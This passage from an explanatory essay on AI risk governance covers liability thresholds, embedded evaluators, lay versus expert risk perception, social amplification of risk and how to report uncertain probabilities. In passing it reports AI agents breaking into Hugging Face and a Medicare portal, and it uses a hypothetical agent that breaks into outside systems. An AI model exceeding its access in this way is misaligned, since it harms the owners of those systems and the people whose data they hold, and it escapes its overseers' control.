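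Suppose a miss costs society 99 times as much as a false alarm, but the company would bear only a tenth of that cost. The threshold for society is 1%. If the company considers only its own losses, its threshold is:

F/(F + 0.1 × 99F) = 1/10.9 ≈ 9%

At a 5% probability of harm, the company would release the model and society would want it held back, even if they agreed on all the facts. Legal liability can narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under Amodei's proposals for American legislation, companies would remain liable even if they followed the new safety rules.

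Amodei also proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block a model under certain conditions. If the auditors only estimated the danger and a government agency decided whether to block the model, this would be close to the 1983 separation. Breyer's expert group, by contrast, would have both compared risks and set priorities. But an auditor who sees only final scores can't tell how the company classified doubtful cases, which may have changed the result.

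Embedded evaluators could check this. They are outsiders who work inside a company with the same kind of access as its employees, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. They could read the records of individual runs, ask why the testers discarded some of them, and notice if the company changed its definition of a failure. This would usefully extend ordinary peer review, but it would create an extended peer community only if the evaluators included or represented the people who would be harmed. The evaluators may also be reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access.

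Amodei's plan would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests why voluntary rules may not be enough, since a company that waits longer than its rivals is the only one held back by the delay.

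None of these arrangements gives the public much say in setting the threshold. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar and Amodei could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about a ban, because Amodei thinks the world would lose much more by stopping, and evaluators can't settle that disagreement for them. OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, although InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

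The timing of the decision matters too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk, then compares the results with the criteria. A legislature or regulator could set the criteria for AI in public, after hearing from the people a model might harm and the people who would lose from a delay. If it did this before the tests began, a company couldn't loosen the criteria after seeing its model's results.

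## Reporting AI risk to the public and to decision-makers

When a legislature consults the public before setting limits on AI, the public and the experts will often disagree about the danger. If people have misjudged the facts, officials can explain the evidence and follow the experts. If people instead accept the experts' figures but care about something the figures leave out, explaining the figures again won't resolve the disagreement.

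### What people meant by "risky"

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began studying such disagreements in the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks*, they gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming, pesticides and nuclear power. Participants ranked these from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others relative to it. A score of 200 meant they judged an item 20 times as risky.

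Two lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. A third lay group ranked it eighth, and experts thought it much less risky than any of the lay groups did. The experts considered surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did.

The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed these estimates closely, but the lay groups' scores followed them only moderately. Ignorance of the death tolls can't fully explain this difference. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people who were asked for annual deaths gave figures somewhat like the technical estimates. Their risk scores differed even from their own figures, so by "risk" they seem to have meant more than deaths in a typical year.

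To find out what else they meant, the researchers had people rate each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, voluntary risks also tended to seem familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind such correlations, reduced the nine characteristics to two factors, how much dread a hazard evokes and how poorly people think it is understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every characteristic, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, scored much better.

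Of the nine characteristics, dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' risk scores weren't related to any of the nine.

The two factors depend partly on which characteristics the researchers chose. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were, people put homicide close to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the characteristics were very different. Slovic and colleagues accept that there is no single correct map of how people think about risk.

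### Mistakes about facts and differences in values

An objectivist can read these results as a reason to correct the public. In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) argues that governments should generally follow the statistical evidence and educate people who misjudge the risks. He points out that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. One reason is the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

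Such mistakes can affect budgets. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' concerns with the public's. Radioactive waste was among the public's main health concerns, but the experts didn't rank it at all. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, was near the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated it a high risk. The agency noted that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

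Sunstein also doubts that dread explains people's risk scores. Someone who wrongly thinks pesticides kill huge numbers of people will probably also say she dreads them, so the dread may result from the factual mistake. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th. That gap makes sense if people were thinking about deaths, but is hard to explain by how voluntary each activity is. Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* also disputes the prevailing view that ordinary people just have a richer idea of risk than experts do.

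People's risk scores differed from their own estimates of annual deaths, which counts against the simplest version of Sunstein's explanation. If people were scoring only deaths, their scores should follow their estimates, however inaccurate. But those estimates were for an ordinary year. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of participants expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in a given year.

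Much of the disagreement about nuclear power was therefore about facts, but the public wasn't necessarily wrong. The figure of 3,300 deaths doesn't include later deaths from cancer, which participants may have counted. Lewis's review group also found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

A constructivist would instead widen the assessment to include what people care about. At Stephen Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power but still feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. Troxell and colleagues similarly complain that engineers' assessments don't respond to what the public fears, partly because engineers treat concerns they can't quantify as less relevant.

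The EPA tried a modest version of this in one analysis of limits on arsenic, where it increased the monetary value of the risk by 7% because people can't choose or control their exposure. This has the advantage of stating the value judgement openly, so others can argue for 0% or 50%. But a similar adjustment for dread could bring a factual mistake back into the assessment. If people dread a chemical because they think it kills thousands when it kills ten, giving extra weight to their dread moves the assessment part of the way back toward the false number.

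Aven's view lies between these two. He says in the University of Stavanger podcast that the public sometimes notices uncertainties experts leave out. The second psychometric factor gives this view some support, because someone who calls a hazard poorly understood is judging the knowledge behind the estimates. But a technology can be unfamiliar to the public and well known to engineers, so an assessor still has to check whether experts lack the knowledge too.

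### AI experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 experts who lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. Nobody has a complete list of AI experts to compare this group with, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

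| Answer | Experts | Public | What a difference could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% | Probability |
| It will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% | Probability |
| It will have a very or somewhat positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Probability and values |
| It will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | Probability, values and who gains |
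| I am extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | Probability and values |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | Control |
| I worry more that regulation won't go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% | Values and trust |
| I am not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | Trust |

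The answers to the two questions about jobs are predictions, so one group can turn out to be wrong. The public was more pessimistic about jobs in general, but the experts were almost twice as likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. Bringing public opinion into line with the experts would therefore mean making people more worried about truck drivers' jobs.

Other differences may not involve a mistake. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, so an AI researcher who expects to benefit personally from AI and a cashier who doesn't can both be right. Whether AI's effect on the country is "positive" depends on what happens and on how people weigh, say, cheaper services against lost jobs.

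The two groups largely agreed on control and regulation. Trust varied more with where the experts worked. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

The experts' answers also differed by gender, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women, ignoring anyone who gave another answer about gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, and the gap between experts and the public would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 33.

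To separate probability from values properly, a survey would have to ask people how much harm they expect and then how bad they think that harm would be, much as Slovic and colleagues compared risk scores with estimates of deaths. A question about "concern" combines the two. Correcting the public's estimates also requires a correct figure, and experts disagree too much about the probability of extinction to supply one.

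A newer survey, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), covered 5,023 American adults in June 2025. About half expected increased use of AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. The survey didn't include experts, so it can't show whether their views and the public's have moved closer together. Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

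### How reports change on the way to the public

Most people hear about incidents like these through several intermediaries. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out a framework for what happens on the way:

1. An event, such as an accident or a discovery of pollution, produces information.
2. "Amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, select some of this information, interpret it and pass it on.
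3. People respond, for example by protesting or by refusing to buy a product.
4. These responses have further effects, such as lawsuits and stricter rules, and they can make the original hazard larger or smaller.

The social processes that amplify some dangers can make others seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include radon in houses and driving without a seat belt.

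The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how large the further effects can be. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the radioactivity it released would probably kill nobody. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power. An assessment that counted only deaths would have missed nearly all of these effects.

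Assessors can shape information about a risk even before they report it. In 1984, the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was alarmed about them, although it knew that people also breathed in significant amounts of the chemical from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

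Claims about AI change in similar ways when journalists report them. Journalists reported Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, and news outlets compared ARC-AGI-3 scores obtained with different harnesses. We can call these reports misleading because we can check them against the original figures.

It is hard to accept Kasperson and colleagues' claim that there is no "true" risk to contrast with a "distorted" one. They think public responses help determine the nature and size of a risk. Yet they also say that attenuation can lead people to underestimate the risk from radon, which makes sense only if radon does some amount of harm whatever people think of it. Their framework works better if we separate the harm a hazard does directly from the harm people's responses add, and treat both as real harms that people can misjudge.

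Sunstein complains that the framework lists influences without explaining how they produce widespread fear. He suggests that people often rely on what others seem to believe, so one person's opinion can spread through a whole community. Suppose a reader gives some danger from AI a 5% probability. She then reads about a test result that is twice as likely if the danger is real:

5/95 × 2 = 10/95, which is a probability of about 10%

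Four other outlets then repeat the story. If she treats the five articles as five independent results, she doubles the odds five times:

5/95 × 2⁵ = 160/95, which is a probability of about 63%

She has still seen only one result. Experts can make the same mistake when they cite one another, and Sunstein accepts that they are vulnerable to it.

People can react strongly to a nearly harmless event without distorting the risk, though. Slovic and colleagues suggest that accidents matter partly because people learn from them about future trouble. For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI agent breaks into outside systems in 1 of every million runs, and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 of every 10,000. If exactly one break-in occurs in the first 10,000 runs, she should become about 80% sure of the higher rate. Her average estimate of the rate then rises more than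 sevenfold, even if the break-in hurt nobody. The Medicare breach could similarly justify serious concern even if the agent opened no patient's records.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Some critics think warnings about human extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Price quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who complained that people worried about an AI apocalypse obsess over "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". If the critics are right, even an accurate warning about extinction could do harm.

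Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then compared people's concerns. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

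Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

A reader can worry about several AI risks at once, but a government must divide a limited budget and staff among them. If a regulator has ten inspectors and assigns six to extreme risks, only four are left to investigate biased hiring software, even if every inspector worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance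 agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers would need to compare budgets, hearings and investigations over time, because a survey about headlines doesn't measure how a ministry spends its money.

### Four ways to report the same risk

A hypothetical water company wants an AI agent to control its pumps. The harm in question is an outage that leaves at least 10,000 homes without water for a day during the agent's first year.

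The assessor thinks the chance of such an outage is 1% if the night staff catch the agent's mistakes in time, and 11% if they don't. She is 90% confident that they would, but nobody has tested this. Her overall probability is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

She could report this in four ways.

| Form | What she writes | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "The chance of a major outage in the first year is 2%." | That the figure averages two very different situations, and that it depends on an untested assumption |
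| Range | "The chance is between 1% and 11%." | Which end is more likely, and why the range is so wide |
| Verbal label | "The risk is low." | The probability, the size of the outage, the period, and whether "low" means that she finds the risk acceptable |
| Likelihood with strength of knowledge | "A major outage in the first year is unlikely, at about 2%, but the evidence is weak. The figure assumes the night staff would probably catch the agent's mistakes, which nobody has tested. If they wouldn't, it is 11%." | How she decided that the evidence was "weak", and who would suffer most in an outage |

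Suppose the company's managers will approve the agent only if the chance of a major outage is below 5%. Given the single number, they would approve it immediately. They couldn't decide from the range, because it includes values on both sides of their limit, and from "low" they would learn only what the assessor thinks. Given the last form, they would have a reason to test the night staff first. If the staff pass a convincing test, the chance is 1% and the managers can approve the agent, but if the staff fail, the chance is 11% and the managers shouldn't approve it.

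The managers can usually wait before deciding, and the strength of the evidence behind the 2% figure helps them judge whether waiting is likely to change the answer. If they had to decide at once and could never learn anything more, a Bayesian could object that the strength of the evidence makes no difference, because the expected harm would be the same whether the figure came from a thousand similar companies or from an untested assumption.

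Assessors also need to explain what a range covers. The 1% and 11% here are the chances under two assumptions. Another assessor might use the same numbers for the lowest and highest estimates from her team, or for an interval she thinks has a 95% chance of containing the long-run rate. Readers who don't know which she means can't tell whether 15% would be surprising.

Verbal labels are easy to remember, but they can hide a change in what they cover. If a developer rates the risk from one model "very low" and the risk from the next "low", the second model may be more likely to cause harm. But the rating may also have risen because the developer included more kinds of harm, allowed more people to use the model or became less sure of its safeguards. The two labels are comparable only if they cover the same harms, period, users and safeguards.

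"Low" can also mean different things to a company and to a regulator. If 50 water companies each face a 2% annual chance of a major outage, each can reasonably call its own risk low, but the regulator should expect about one outage a year.

Some labels describe a hazard, while others describe the risk that remains after precautions. OpenAI's "Critical" label describes what Astra can do before its safeguards are taken into account. A reader who saw only that label might think OpenAI had released a model it expected to cause a disaster. If they saw only OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were good enough, they might not realise how much the model's safety depended on them.

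Aven doesn't insist on precise numbers. In the podcast, he suggests four kinds of statement:

- A scenario is not likely, and there is some evidence for this.
- A scenario has a probability below 1%, but the evidence is relatively weak and some key assumptions are questionable.
- A scenario is plausible, because some evidence indicates that it could happen.
- An event will probably kill between 100 and 10,000 people, and the knowledge behind this prediction is moderately strong.

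In each case, he also wants the assessor to present the evidence. This matters most for the third statement, because "plausible" alone is about as vague as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and could describe a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

Some AI evaluators already report the strength of their knowledge, as METR did with Sol's time horizon and Apollo Research did with Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. Without their warnings, a reader could easily have taken the results for firm measurements of how capable or safe the models were.

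Ratings of the strength of knowledge can be uninformative too. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to call favourable evidence "strong", while a cautious assessor could call all evidence "weak" to avoid blame. Outsiders can challenge either judgement only if the assessor names the main assumptions and explains how the result would change if they were wrong. The water company's managers could then ask for a night-time drill, and customers who might lose their water could ask to see the results.
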